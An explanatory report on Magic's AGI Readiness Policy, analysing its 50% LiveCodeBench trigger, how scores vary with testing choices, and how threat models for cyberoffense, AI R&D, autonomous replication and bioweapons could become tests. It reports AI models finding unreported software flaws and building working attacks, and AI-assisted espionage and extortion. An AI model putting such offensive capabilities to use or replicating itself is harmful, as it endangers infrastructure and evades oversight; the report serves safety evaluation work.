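# Magic's AGI Readiness Policy and its coding-capability trigger

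## What Magic promised, and when

Magic, an American start-up that trains AI models to write software, published its AGI Readiness Policy in 2024. The policy explains how Magic will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds any. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. When Magic wrote the policy, it had no frontier model, meaning one at or near the best performance available at the time, and it put off most of the testing until it had one. The policy's central promise takes effect once a Magic model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems.

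That makes it a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only once a stated condition comes true. The condition here is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of problems marked in a standard way so that anyone can compare models by a single number. "Evaluation" is a broader term for any organized test of what a model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it, for example by breaking into the control systems of a power grid. Much of what Magic promises to protect is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

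### The company

Magic is a San Francisco company founded in 2022, with 47 employees, according to Built In's jobs listing *Magic (magic.dev)*. Its founders are Eric Steinberger, the chief executive, and Sebastian De Ro, the chief technology officer. Investor CapitalG's page *Magic* describes it as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Magic wants to automate AI research and code generation. Its recruiting text on Wellfound's *Magic AI careers* calls this the most promising path to safe AGI, because automated researchers could improve models and solve alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) more reliably than humans can alone. Steinberger also holds that a company with this goal has to train its own large models, which Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing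 AGI* counts among his unusual views. Training its own models means Magic can't leave much of the danger testing to a supplier, as a company that rents a model can.

This aim is in tension with the policy. Magic includes AI R&D among the dangers the policy covers, and its critical threshold includes a model that can effectively replace high-level machine-learning researchers. A company trying to automate AI research is trying to build something very like that model, whereas Magic would regard a model that helps make a bioweapon as an accident of training.

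### Why AI companies publish safety frameworks

Magic's policy followed a recent practice, introduced in 2023 by METR, a research organization that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. A developer writes down in advance which dangers it will test for and how it will respond to the results. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first example to September 2023, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy. These documents go by many names, but the usual general term is "safety framework". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them and finds these recurring parts: levels of capability that would pose severe risk, security for model weights, limits on what users can get a released model to do, and conditions for halting.

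One reason to write such commitments down early is that frontier AI companies may not be able to improve their safety rules by learning from accidents, as aviation and nuclear power largely did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the research group SaferAI that grades the same twelve companies. They note that some of the possible harms are irreversible or global, and that capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably. Competition is another reason, since a company that has just trained an expensive model is badly placed to decide how much risk to accept.

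A company can write a framework mainly as its own working plan, in which case vague language does little harm and leaves room to learn. It can also publish the framework so that regulators, customers and the public can check what it does against what it said. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks work better as internal plans, because so many of the important promises depend on words like "appropriate". Magic's policy is a partial exception, since it contains a number that an outsider could in principle look up.

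Governments then turned the custom into a pledge. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the signatories included Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI in France and Naver in South Korea. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it assesses the risks of its models and when it would hold one back. They also promised to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if their safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level.

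Magic joined the original sixteen signatories on 7 February 2025, along with the chipmaker Nvidia and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, a few days before a follow-up summit in Paris. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the addition of new organizations on that date, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, names them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, lists six signatories without one, including MiniMax and 01.ai.

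Legal duties came later still, after Magic had written its policy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53, both from 2025, call for frameworks from the developers they cover.

### Dating the policy

The best evidence for the policy's date is its table of coding scores for the best public models "as of publishing". The top entry is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 20 June 2024, and every testing window in the table ends at the start of that month. The table omits OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in September 2024 and was much better at problems of this kind. Magic may have copied its figures from a leaderboard that was some weeks out of date, so the table doesn't establish the exact day, but it strongly suggests the summer of 2024. The March edition of METR's comparison (METR, 2025) already links to the policy on Magic's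 website.

Magic's policy therefore came about half a year before the company signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025. Magic deserves some credit for writing a framework before it had promised anyone one, especially as a small company without a frontier model. But companies that sign the Seoul commitments agree to define the point at which risk becomes intolerable. Magic calls the danger levels in its policy "high-level, illustrative" and leaves the detailed evaluations and safeguards for later. Signing would have been a natural occasion to add some of that detail.

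Magic seems not to have revised its policy. METR's index has a "last updated" field for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none for Magic. Stelling and colleagues, in a study they were still revising in March 2026, graded the text in which Magic introduces "an initial version" of its policy. Over a similar period, Anthropic revised its own policy many times, reaching version 3.4 in 2026. Frequent revision isn't good in itself, because a company can weaken its promises. But Magic wrote that it would improve its list of threats iteratively, and it gave its board of directors the power to raise the coding threshold or change the benchmarks, with advice from outside experts. There is no public sign that the board has used that power, so the 2024 text is still the one to judge the company by.

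### From a coding score to safeguards

Under the policy, Magic must write and run dangerous-capability evaluations once its models reach a set coding score. It must then adopt safeguards or pause if the results require it.

Until a model reaches the score, Magic has promised mainly to keep testing its models on coding benchmarks, compare the results with those of the best public models, and report on the policy's progress. Stelling and colleagues read the policy as requiring the tests at least once a quarter.

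If a new model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, the engineers must tell Magic's leadership and board immediately. Magic must then expand the policy to include a full set of evaluations and planned safeguards before any "substantial further model development" and before releasing the model to the public. If adequate evaluations are not ready when the model passes the threshold, Magic has promised to halt further model development until they are. A model can also count as having passed the threshold, with the same duties, if it does significantly better than public models on Magic's private software engineering benchmarks.

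An internal team writes and runs the evaluations, with input from relevant experts. Magic's name for the dangers they must cover is its Covered Threat Models, a threat model being a proposed way in which AI could cause a major catastrophe. There are four:

- cyberoffense, meaning attacks on computer systems
- AI R&D, meaning a large speed-up or automation of AI research
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model keeps itself running and makes copies of itself
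- biological weapons assistance, which Magic includes with the word "potentially" in front

Each danger has a red line, the level at which Magic must act. If the evaluations show that a model has crossed one, Magic has to tighten the security of its weights and limit what the model will do for users before offering it widely. In the worst case, Magic must delay or pause development until it has mitigated or contained the danger.

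Suppose a model scores 45% on LiveCodeBench and does nothing remarkable on the private benchmarks. It would not trigger danger testing, even if it were very good at finding security holes, so the evaluations would miss that ability. If it scored 55% instead, it would trigger the testing, but Magic would not need to add any safeguards if the model stayed below every red line. The safeguards or the pause would apply only if the model passed both 50% and a red line.

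AI developers commonly use a simple test to decide when to run a more thorough one. Google DeepMind, for example, runs "early warning evaluations", and a result above an alert threshold leads to a closer look. Those evaluations test for dangerous capabilities directly, whereas Magic's screen measures programming skill and treats it as a proxy for every kind of danger. METR singles out Magic and xAI for relying on quantitative benchmarks more than other companies do, but one of xAI's thresholds is the share of restricted biology and chemistry questions that its model answers, which at least measures the behavior xAI is worried about. Magic's proxy is reasonable for cyberoffense and AI R&D, because both draw heavily on coding. It is hard to see why coding skill and the ability to help build biological weapons would emerge together, except that larger and better models tend to improve at everything.

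The policy is also inconsistent about when Magic's commitments take effect. In one passage, Magic commits to having its evaluations and planned safeguards in place by the time it deploys models that exceed "the current frontier" of coding. In another, the duty begins at the end of the training run in which a model passes 50% on the benchmark. A company that crossed the threshold but kept the model for internal use could cite the first passage to argue that nothing was due yet. The promise to halt further development weakens that argument, because it applies when a model crosses the threshold and does not mention release. The end of the training run is therefore the better starting point for anyone applying the policy.

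### Why Magic chose to wait

Magic gives two reasons for not writing the evaluations immediately. First, it reasons that a model weaker than those already on the market gives a criminal nothing new. It therefore compares its models with public ones to find out whether any of its own might have more dangerous abilities than what is already available. Second, it wants commitments that "hold true over time" and that draw on the latest models and threat analyses "rather than speculations". Tests designed in 2024 for a model that might arrive years later could well be the wrong tests.

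The argument from danger is fairly strong for a company well behind the leaders, but it has two gaps. First, it assumes that the stronger public models have safeguards or are harmless without them, and that a weaker model with no safeguards is not easier to misuse. Second, it supports a threshold that moves with the competition, whereas Magic promised a fixed number. In the summer of 2024 the two thresholds were nearly the same, because the best public model in Magic's table scored just under 50%. Once other companies' models had passed that score, a Magic model could cross the threshold and still be far from the state of the art. Magic foresaw this, and wrote that it might raise the threshold if public evidence showed that models above it can spread freely without catastrophic risk. Until the board raises it, a model above 50% triggers the duties whether or not it leads the field.

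Stelling and colleagues object to the waiting itself. They argue that a company should do as much of its planning as possible before it develops a model, in case the model turns out riskier than expected. Magic partly answers this objection by promising to halt if it is caught unprepared, and to stay halted until it is ready. If the company really does stop, being late delays its own work instead of putting everyone else at risk. But the halt covers only missing evaluations, not a model that was already dangerous while its coding score was still below the threshold. For that case, Magic's reasons for waiting rest only on the hope that coding ability and danger rise together.

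## Measuring whether a model has crossed the coding threshold

The duties in Magic's policy begin when a model meets either of two conditions, one based on a public benchmark and the other on private ones. The first, in the wording that METR quotes, is that the model turns out "at the end of a training run" to "exceed a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench". The second, which Stelling and colleagues quote, is that the model outperforms the best public models on Magic's in-house software engineering benchmarks by a margin that Magic has set but not published.

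Outsiders can verify little about the private form of the threshold. Private tests keep other developers from training their models on the questions, but they also raise problems of trust, as Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Magic chose the tasks and the margin, and it could change either without anyone noticing. The public score looks far more definite, but it also leaves much unspecified.

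### How LiveCodeBench works

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) takes its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold regular programming contests. The paper describes 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder. Each problem sets out a small puzzle in ordinary language, gives a few example inputs with the correct outputs, and requires a program that handles any valid input. The researchers chose easier contest problems, using AtCoder's beginner rounds and Codeforces' lower divisions, and dropped problems above a certain difficulty rating because the models of the time could hardly solve any of them. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that a model can do half of what a strong human competitor can.

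The model answers with a Python program. The benchmark runs that program on hidden tests, an average of about 17 per problem, and counts it as correct only if it passes all of them. AtCoder publishes its tests but LeetCode doesn't, so for LeetCode problems the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write small programs that generate test inputs.

The "live" in the name refers to the contest date attached to each problem. Models learn from large collections of internet text, which may include the benchmark's own problems and solutions, a fault researchers call contamination. To avoid this, a tester can use only problems that appeared after the model's training data ends. One DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from that September, the month DeepSeek released its models, so a tester who used only the May problems would have put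 it above Magic's threshold.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves when it gets one attempt at each. To estimate it, Jain and colleagues generated ten answers per problem and took the fraction that were correct. A problem the model solves in 30% of its attempts therefore adds 0.30 to the total. Some testers instead give credit if any of several attempts succeeds. With five independent attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the same problem would add 0.83.

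Across a whole benchmark, the gap between pass@1 and pass@5 depends on how a model's successes are spread across the problems. If a model solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half, it scores 30% at pass@1 and 49.5% at pass@5. Magic wrote "accuracy" without naming either measure. Pass@1 is the natural reading, since people normally mean that by a LiveCodeBench score.

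### What the tester has to decide

Two competent testers could follow Magic's wording faithfully and get different answers, because the wording settles only some of what a test requires.

| Choice | What Magic's trigger settles |
|---|---|
| Pass mark | More than 50% |
| Moment of testing | The end of a training run |
| Programming language | Python, by the benchmark's default |
| Task | Not stated; writing code is the usual one |
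| Attempts per problem | Not stated; "accuracy" suggests pass@1 |
| Problem window | Not stated, though Magic's table of public scores gives dates |
| Difficulty mix | Not stated |
| Reasoning budget | Not stated |
| Tools and error messages | Not stated |

The reasoning budget probably matters most. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester can choose how long it runs. *CurveShift* (2026), an analysis of progress in AI agents, uses LiveCodeBench results that list one model's low, medium and high reasoning settings as separate entries. In *LiveCodeBench* (2026), the testing company Vals AI reports that one of Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 58% with reasoning on, which is above Magic's threshold, and 36% with it off, which is below.

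More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's score. An early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 47% with reasoning and 57% without. It makes sense to try several settings and report the best result, since the test is meant to measure what the model can do. Testers call this elicitation. METR compares twelve company policies and finds a commitment to elicitation in seven, not including Magic's.

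Tools can also raise a model's score. LiveCodeBench has a separate task in which the model sees the error its program produced and can try to repair it. Jain and colleagues found that this raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on medium-difficulty problems from 24.5% to 36.9%. Magic is building coding agents, and an agent that can run its own code gets this kind of feedback all the time, so a test that allows only one attempt and no feedback will understate what it can do.

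The mix of problems can also change the outcome when a score is close to the threshold. A hypothetical model that solves 90% of easy problems, 40% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones would score 49.4% on the full set of 511. It would score 50.4% on the LeetCode problems alone, because fewer of them are hard, and 48.4% on the AtCoder problems alone. Testers would have to call the board only if they used the LeetCode problems alone.

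Programming language is less of a concern because the original benchmark covers only Python, though this also makes the measurement narrow. *Multi-LCB* (2026) extends the problems to twelve languages and reports that Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), scores 55% in Python, 35% in Go and 44% on average across all twelve. Even the Python score depends on who runs the test. *NousCoder-14B*, Nous Research's report on a competitive-programming model built from Qwen3-14B, lists a score of 61% for the unmodified Qwen3-14B on problems from August 2024 to May 2025.

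The benchmark's system of dating problems has begun to fail. Vals AI says the newest version has over 1,000 problems from between May 2023 and 2025, so none of them is new for a model whose training data runs into 2026. Testers can gather newer contest problems or accept that memorization may account for part of the score. Contamination raises scores, so a safety trigger mostly errs toward being met too early. But contamination also gives a reluctant company grounds to dispute the result. Magic's wording doesn't specify which score counts if a model gets 55% on the published problems and 47% on a handful of newer ones.

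### How far to trust a score near 50%

Even with every setting fixed, a score is an estimate, because a benchmark contains only a few hundred of the problems that contests might have set, and a different few hundred would have given a somewhat different score. For a score p on n problems, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. A model that scores 48% on 400 problems has a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52/400), or 2.5 percentage points, and an interval from about 43% to 53%, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

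By the same arithmetic, a model that would solve 52% of all such problems has about a one in five chance of being missed because it scores 50% or less on a set of 400. For a model that would solve 55%, the chance is about one in fifty. Measuring a score to within one percentage point would take around 9,600 problems, many times more than LiveCodeBench contains.

Repeating the test on the same problems averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the score still depends on which problems the contests happened to set. If a model always solves the same 48% and always fails the rest, repeating the test adds no information. Jain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 349 problems from their 511 and estimated the noise from the choice of problems at 1 to 1.5 points. That is lower than the formula gives, perhaps because sets drawn from one small collection share so many problems. They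 still advise caution about small differences between models.

Magic's wording refers to the measured score, so on a literal reading a model that scores 48% does not meet the trigger. A careful company would act as soon as the upper end of the confidence interval reached 50%, which on 400 problems means a score of a little over 45%. It might then do some evaluation work sooner than necessary, but if it acted late, it would be developing the model further without the tests it promised.

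### What 50% meant in 2024 and what it means now

Magic set the threshold almost exactly at the level of the best public models at the time. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies in Magic's position, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, measured at pass@1 on problems from April and May 2024. LiveCodeBench was then growing by about 40 problems a month, so the score probably rests on around 80 problems, which would give a 95% interval of about 11 points either way. The score therefore could not show whether the best public model had already crossed Magic's threshold.

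The scores then rose quickly. In Vals AI's tests, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49.6% and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, reached 50.3%. OpenAI's o3, released the following April, scored 83.9%. Scores have risen slowly since then because there is little room left for improvement. The top score on 1 September 2026 was 90.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it no longer distinguishes well between them.

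Laboratories report similar scores themselves. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 87.7% for MAI-Thinking-1, the first model from its new development process, which it ranks among the strongest models of similar size rather than the strongest overall. Models that anyone can download score nearly as high. Vals AI lists DeepSeek V4 at 87.5% and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 87.2%. Even GPT OSS 20B, a small downloadable model from OpenAI, scores 80.4%. Of the 143 entries on the Vals AI list, 117 score above 50%.

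A model that barely passes Magic's threshold today is therefore worse at these problems than many free models. By Magic's own argument for waiting, the threshold is now far too low.

### The fixed score and the moving frontier

Magic also promised that before "publicly deploying models that exceed the current frontier of coding performance", it will evaluate them for dangerous capabilities and make sure that it has sufficient protective measures. The threshold for this promise moves as competitors' models improve. It was once close to the 50% trigger, but the two are now about 40 points apart on LiveCodeBench. Three hypothetical models illustrate how this gap affects Magic's obligations.

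A model that scores 45% sets off neither, so Magic only has to run its routine benchmark tests and report to the board quarterly. The model could still trigger the full duties, but only through the private benchmarks. This could happen at Magic because its early work was on models that take in very long inputs, and such a model might be mediocre at short puzzles but unusually good at navigating a large codebase.

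A model that scores 60% is well past the fixed score, so all the trigger's duties apply, including the report to the board and the halt if the evaluations aren't ready. But the model is also about 30 points behind the leaders, so the promise about the frontier doesn't apply.

Nothing in the policy's wording lets the frontier promise cancel the trigger, though a company in this position might argue that the promise shows what Magic really meant. If testing a model weaker than one that is free to download is a waste of effort, the board can fix that by raising the threshold.

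The policy's requirements at 60% are ambiguous in one respect. The trigger requires Magic to "incorporate" evaluations into its policy, but only the sentence about the frontier plainly requires it to evaluate a particular model before releasing it. On the narrowest reading, Magic could write the tests without running them on the model in question. That reading fits poorly with the rest of the document, because the red lines have no effect until someone runs the tests.

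A model that scores 95% would set a record on LiveCodeBench and incur the same duties. It would also have to be evaluated, with sufficient protection in place, before public release. A company could still dispute that the model had passed "the current frontier", because Magic never tied that phrase to a benchmark. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, finds that developers report results on other tests in recent model documentation. These include SWE-bench Pro, which draws its tasks from real software projects; Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line; and DeepSWE.

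These benchmarks rank models differently. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, scores 88.2% on one version of Terminal-Bench, within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On Vals AI's LiveCodeBench list it scores 80.5%, about the same as the small GPT OSS 20B. A model could therefore score 95% on LiveCodeBench and still trail the leaders at the longer work for which people now use coding models.

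The moving test fits the argument about added danger better, but it is easier to escape, because a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to evaluate anything under it. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards may weaken across the whole industry. Being weaker than the leading model also proves very little if nobody has examined that model carefully. The fixed score has become a poor measure of the frontier, but it has the advantage that no other company's release can raise it.

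### Whether contest problems predict danger

Jain and colleagues don't present LiveCodeBench as a general measure of programming ability. They write that contest problems may not represent the open-ended work people bring to these models, and they recommend adding tests specific to the use in question. They also found only a moderate correlation, 0.72, between scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems and on HumanEval+, an older set of short programming exercises. One small DeepSeek model scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the LiveCodeBench problems. Since two tests of writing short programs correlate only moderately, predictions from contest problems about cyberattacks or biological weapons deserve much less confidence.

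AI R&D and cyberoffense are the closest to programming of the four dangers in Magic's policy, but both involve long projects in large, messy systems. MAI-Thinking-1 scores 87.7% on LiveCodeBench, which uses coding puzzles, and 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses tasks from real projects. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, but a model can evidently be close to the maximum score on puzzles and still have much room to improve on real projects. In its template, METR uses LiveCodeBench only as a rough indicator for AI R&D and has separate benchmarks for cyberoffense and for weapons.

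A contest score can also rise without the model becoming more dangerous. Nous Research raised Qwen3-14B's score from 61% to 68% with four days of further training on 24,000 programming problems, which seems unlikely to teach a model to grow a pathogen or run a criminal business. Missing a real increase in danger is a worse error for a safety trigger. A developer could train a model heavily on biology and neglect its programming, and the contest score would not reflect the added danger.

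The proxy has some support for general-purpose models, whose skills tend to improve together. OpenAI rated o1-preview a "medium" biological risk in 2024 because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats, and the finished o1 later scored almost exactly 50% in Vals AI's tests. This made 50% a defensible starting point, although a single family of models can't establish a rule.

Coding ability is a weak proxy for danger, but this matters less as the 50% threshold ages. When 50% was the frontier, a dangerous model with mediocre coding ability could easily have scored below it. Now almost any general-purpose model good enough to sell will exceed 50%, so the trigger comes close to requiring Magic to test every serious model it trains. If the board raised the threshold to 90% to keep up with the competition, a dangerous model could again easily score below it.

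### What happens between the tests

Magic's wording ties the trigger to the end of a training run, but a model can cross the threshold during the run. Suppose one run ends at 45% and the next, some months later, at 85%, which is roughly the jump from o1 to o3. The model would pass 50% during the second run, and from then on Magic would have weights worth stealing and a tool its staff could use, but no duty to write any evaluations. The halt would begin only after the run ended, when the model was already far above the threshold.

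Other developers test earlier. According to METR, Microsoft promises a first assessment during pre-training (the long initial stage in which a model learns from text), another when that stage ends and another before release. Amazon also tests during training, and Meta starts with an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. Nobody can test continuously, however. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual remedy, a safety buffer. The developer sets a warning threshold below the dangerous level, with a margin measured in months or training compute, so that the model can't reach the dangerous level before the next test.

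Magic's 50% threshold can work as a buffer of this kind if the red lines are much higher, as they probably were in 2024. But the buffer has to be wider than the improvement a single training run can produce, and Magic did not estimate that improvement. If a run can raise a model's score from 45% to 85%, a single test at the end offers little assurance.

It isn't obvious when a training run ends, either. Developers now usually follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports on models that had only been pre-trained. Magic considers tests of their written answers unreliable because such models are very sensitive to a question's wording. It then trained one of them briefly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, using about 0.2% as much computing as pre-training,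 and the model scored above 90% on the AIME, a well-known mathematics contest.

That was mathematics, but LiveCodeBench problems can also be marked automatically, so they suit the same method. A model could finish pre-training with a poor or meaningless score and cross the threshold after very little further work. Anyone applying the trigger should therefore count each stage as a run and test after both. Magic plans to update its policy to cover safety requirements during reinforcement learning.

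Models also improve after training ends, as users find better prompts and engineers connect new tools. For this reason, Microsoft repeats its first assessment at least every six months. Magic wants to build agents that "keep learning after deployment" by drawing on a very long record of their own work, and such an agent could pass 50% without another training run. Staff might catch this when preparing the quarterly report to the board if they rerun the benchmarks with current tools instead of copying the old scores.

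The engineers' duty to alert the board is broader. It covers any evidence that the company's "AI systems" have exceeded the thresholds, and it is not limited to the end of a training run. A system includes the tools around a model as well as its weights. An engineer who sees a half-trained model or an improved agent score 55% should therefore report it the same day, even though a strict reader could say that the duty to write evaluations had not yet begun.

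## Turning the four named threats into tests

Once a model passes the coding threshold, Magic has to find out whether it is dangerous. For each of the four threats, the policy briefly describes a model that would need strong safeguards. Magic calls these descriptions critical capability thresholds. It never explicitly equates them with the red lines, but nothing else in the document could serve as one. Magic left the actual tests to be written later with expert input, so anyone who wants to apply the 2024 text has to do much of the design work first.

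A threat description becomes a test once it specifies who is using the model, what they are trying to do, how well they would have done without it, and what result counts as crossing the threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds in company policies and found that most leave some of these details out. Companies rely on words like "meaningful" and "significant", often don't name a baseline, and may not specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

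The test also has to bring out what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation among the conditions for a valid assessment, along with consistent protocols and appropriate baselines. A model that refuses to help can look like one that is unable to, so evaluators need a version without its safeguards. According to METR, xAI's limit is that its model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry questions. This measures how well the refusals work, not what a thief with the weights could get out of the model.

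### Cyberoffense

Magic's cyber level begins with a general statement that the model "is effective at real-world cyberoffense operations". Three examples follow, separated by semicolons:

- The model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so they have no fix for it.
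- Someone gains access to a major government's classified information that was previously out of reach.
- A talented computer science undergraduate with malicious intent, three months and $1 million of compute has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

Magic doesn't specify whether a model has to meet all three. The sensible reading is that any one is enough, since it would be strange to wait for a theft of state secrets when a student could already shut down a power grid.

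A private company would find the classified-information example almost impossible to test, because it can't lawfully attempt it and doesn't know how governments protect their secrets. The undergraduate example is easier to test because it specifies the attacker, the time and the budget. It still lacks a number for "substantial chance", a definition of "breaking", and an estimate of how often such a student would succeed without the model.

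An evaluator could test this threat by giving ten students a replica of an industrial control system to attack. If all ten failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A faithful trial would also need $10 million of compute, $1 million for each student.

The tenfold reduction is the most precise of the three. Jackson and colleagues identify it as one of the few quantities in any company's cyber threshold. OpenAI once proposed a similar measure: a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

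### Measuring a tenfold fall in cost

To test the tenfold claim, an evaluator needs to compare the cost of finding a flaw with and without the model. In a hypothetical test, the evaluator randomly divides 36 security experts of similar skill into three groups of twelve. Each expert spends 200 hours searching the same set of widely used programs at $150 an hour, so labor costs $360,000 per group. An independent panel counts only flaws that are new, serious and real.

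| Group | Labor | AI costs | Flaws found | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $360,000 | $0 | 6 | $60,000 |
| Best public model | $360,000 | $30,000 | 26 | $15,000 |
| New model | $360,000 | $60,000 | 70 | $6,000 |

The new model cuts the cost exactly tenfold compared with unaided experts, which meets Magic's threshold, but only by a factor of 2.5 compared with experts who already have the best public model, which falls well short. Magic doesn't name the baseline, so the same experiment can be used to conclude that the model meets the threshold or that it doesn't.

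When Magic discusses waiting, it reasons that a model matters if it adds to what is already available. This favors the public-model baseline. But if each new model made flaws 2.5 times cheaper to find than the last one did, no single model would reach the threshold, even though three in a row would cut the cost more than fifteenfold. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI uses one for biology, comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Magic could do the same with the tools of 2024.

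The tenfold figure is also very uncertain, because the unaided group found only six flaws. If each discovery is an independent chance event, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/6 + 1/70), or about 0.43, and the 95% interval for the cost reduction runs from roughly 4 to 23. Narrowing the interval to 8–12.5 would take about fourteen times as many experts and cost around $5 million in labor per group. An evaluator with a normal budget could probably distinguish a twofold reduction from a twentyfold one, but not an eightfold one from a twelvefold one.

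The average can also hide differences between flaws. If most of the 70 were shallow ones that the experts had never bothered to look for, the cost of finding a flaw in a well-defended system might not have changed. The evaluator should therefore choose the targets and severity level beforehand and report each class separately.

Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. If a campaign costs $200,000, including $60,000 to find the flaw, a tenfold cut in the search cost lowers the total by 27%. Under Magic's wording, a tenfold fall in the cost of either discovering flaws or breaking infrastructure counts, and the cost of discovery will probably fall first.

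### How close current models come in cyberoffense

Developers mostly use cheaper substitutes for trials like this. Open benchmarks such as Cybench set automatically marked security challenges. They are easy to repeat, but they break an attack into small pieces. A cyber range, a simulated network, tests a whole intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has one called "Last Ones", which imitates a company's network. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that it is a chain of 32 steps, that the institute estimates a skilled human attacker would need about 20 hours to finish it, and that AI has completed it. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for a government's findings. Even if the account is accurate, a simulated office network is quite different from a working power station.

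OpenAI has published stronger evidence. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that the model had reached that level. One way to reach it is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, that were made public between June and August. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it combined unknown flaws into a working attack on each.

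These results don't give Magic's ratio. OpenAI reports that Astra needed far fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is one measure of cost, but it doesn't report a comparable cost for human experts. Still, skilled labor is the main expense in finding flaws, and Astra can do much of that work unguided. A model like Astra has therefore very likely crossed Magic's line when compared with experts working without AI. Anthropic also described Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as its strongest models in cyber tasks when it released them.

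The opening statement about real-world operations was arguably true even earlier. Jackson and colleagues describe a November 2025 Anthropic investigation, which found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to do 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Earlier that year, a criminal with limited technical skills had used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. Neither case required the spectacular abilities in Magic's examples. Jackson and colleagues worry that thresholds based on such abilities miss gradual improvements in ordinary crime, and Magic's examples have that weakness.

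### AI R&D

A model reaches Magic's AI R&D level if it greatly speeds up the growth of effective compute or can "effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers". Effective compute is the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for better methods that get more out of the same hardware. Magic warns that such a model could help spread or strengthen other dangerous AI capabilities.

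Growth in effective compute is measurable, but Magic gives no normal rate for comparison and no figure for a "dramatic" increase. OpenAI's highest level for AI self-improvement, as METR quotes it, is more specific. One way to reach it is for a model to produce a full generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

It is also hard to tell how much of any speed-up comes from AI. Suppose a company's effective compute normally grows fourfold a year, with a factor of two from extra hardware and a factor of two from better methods. The next year it grows tenfold. If hardware grew fivefold, methods improved at the usual rate and there is no speed-up to attribute to AI. If hardware only doubled, methods improved fivefold, which is about 2.3 years of normal progress in one year. The evaluator would still have to work out how much of that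 improvement came from the model and how much from the staff.

An evaluator who waits for this evidence will also get it late, because the speed-up has to happen before anyone can measure it. OpenAI therefore calls the speed-up a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that does research better than humans.

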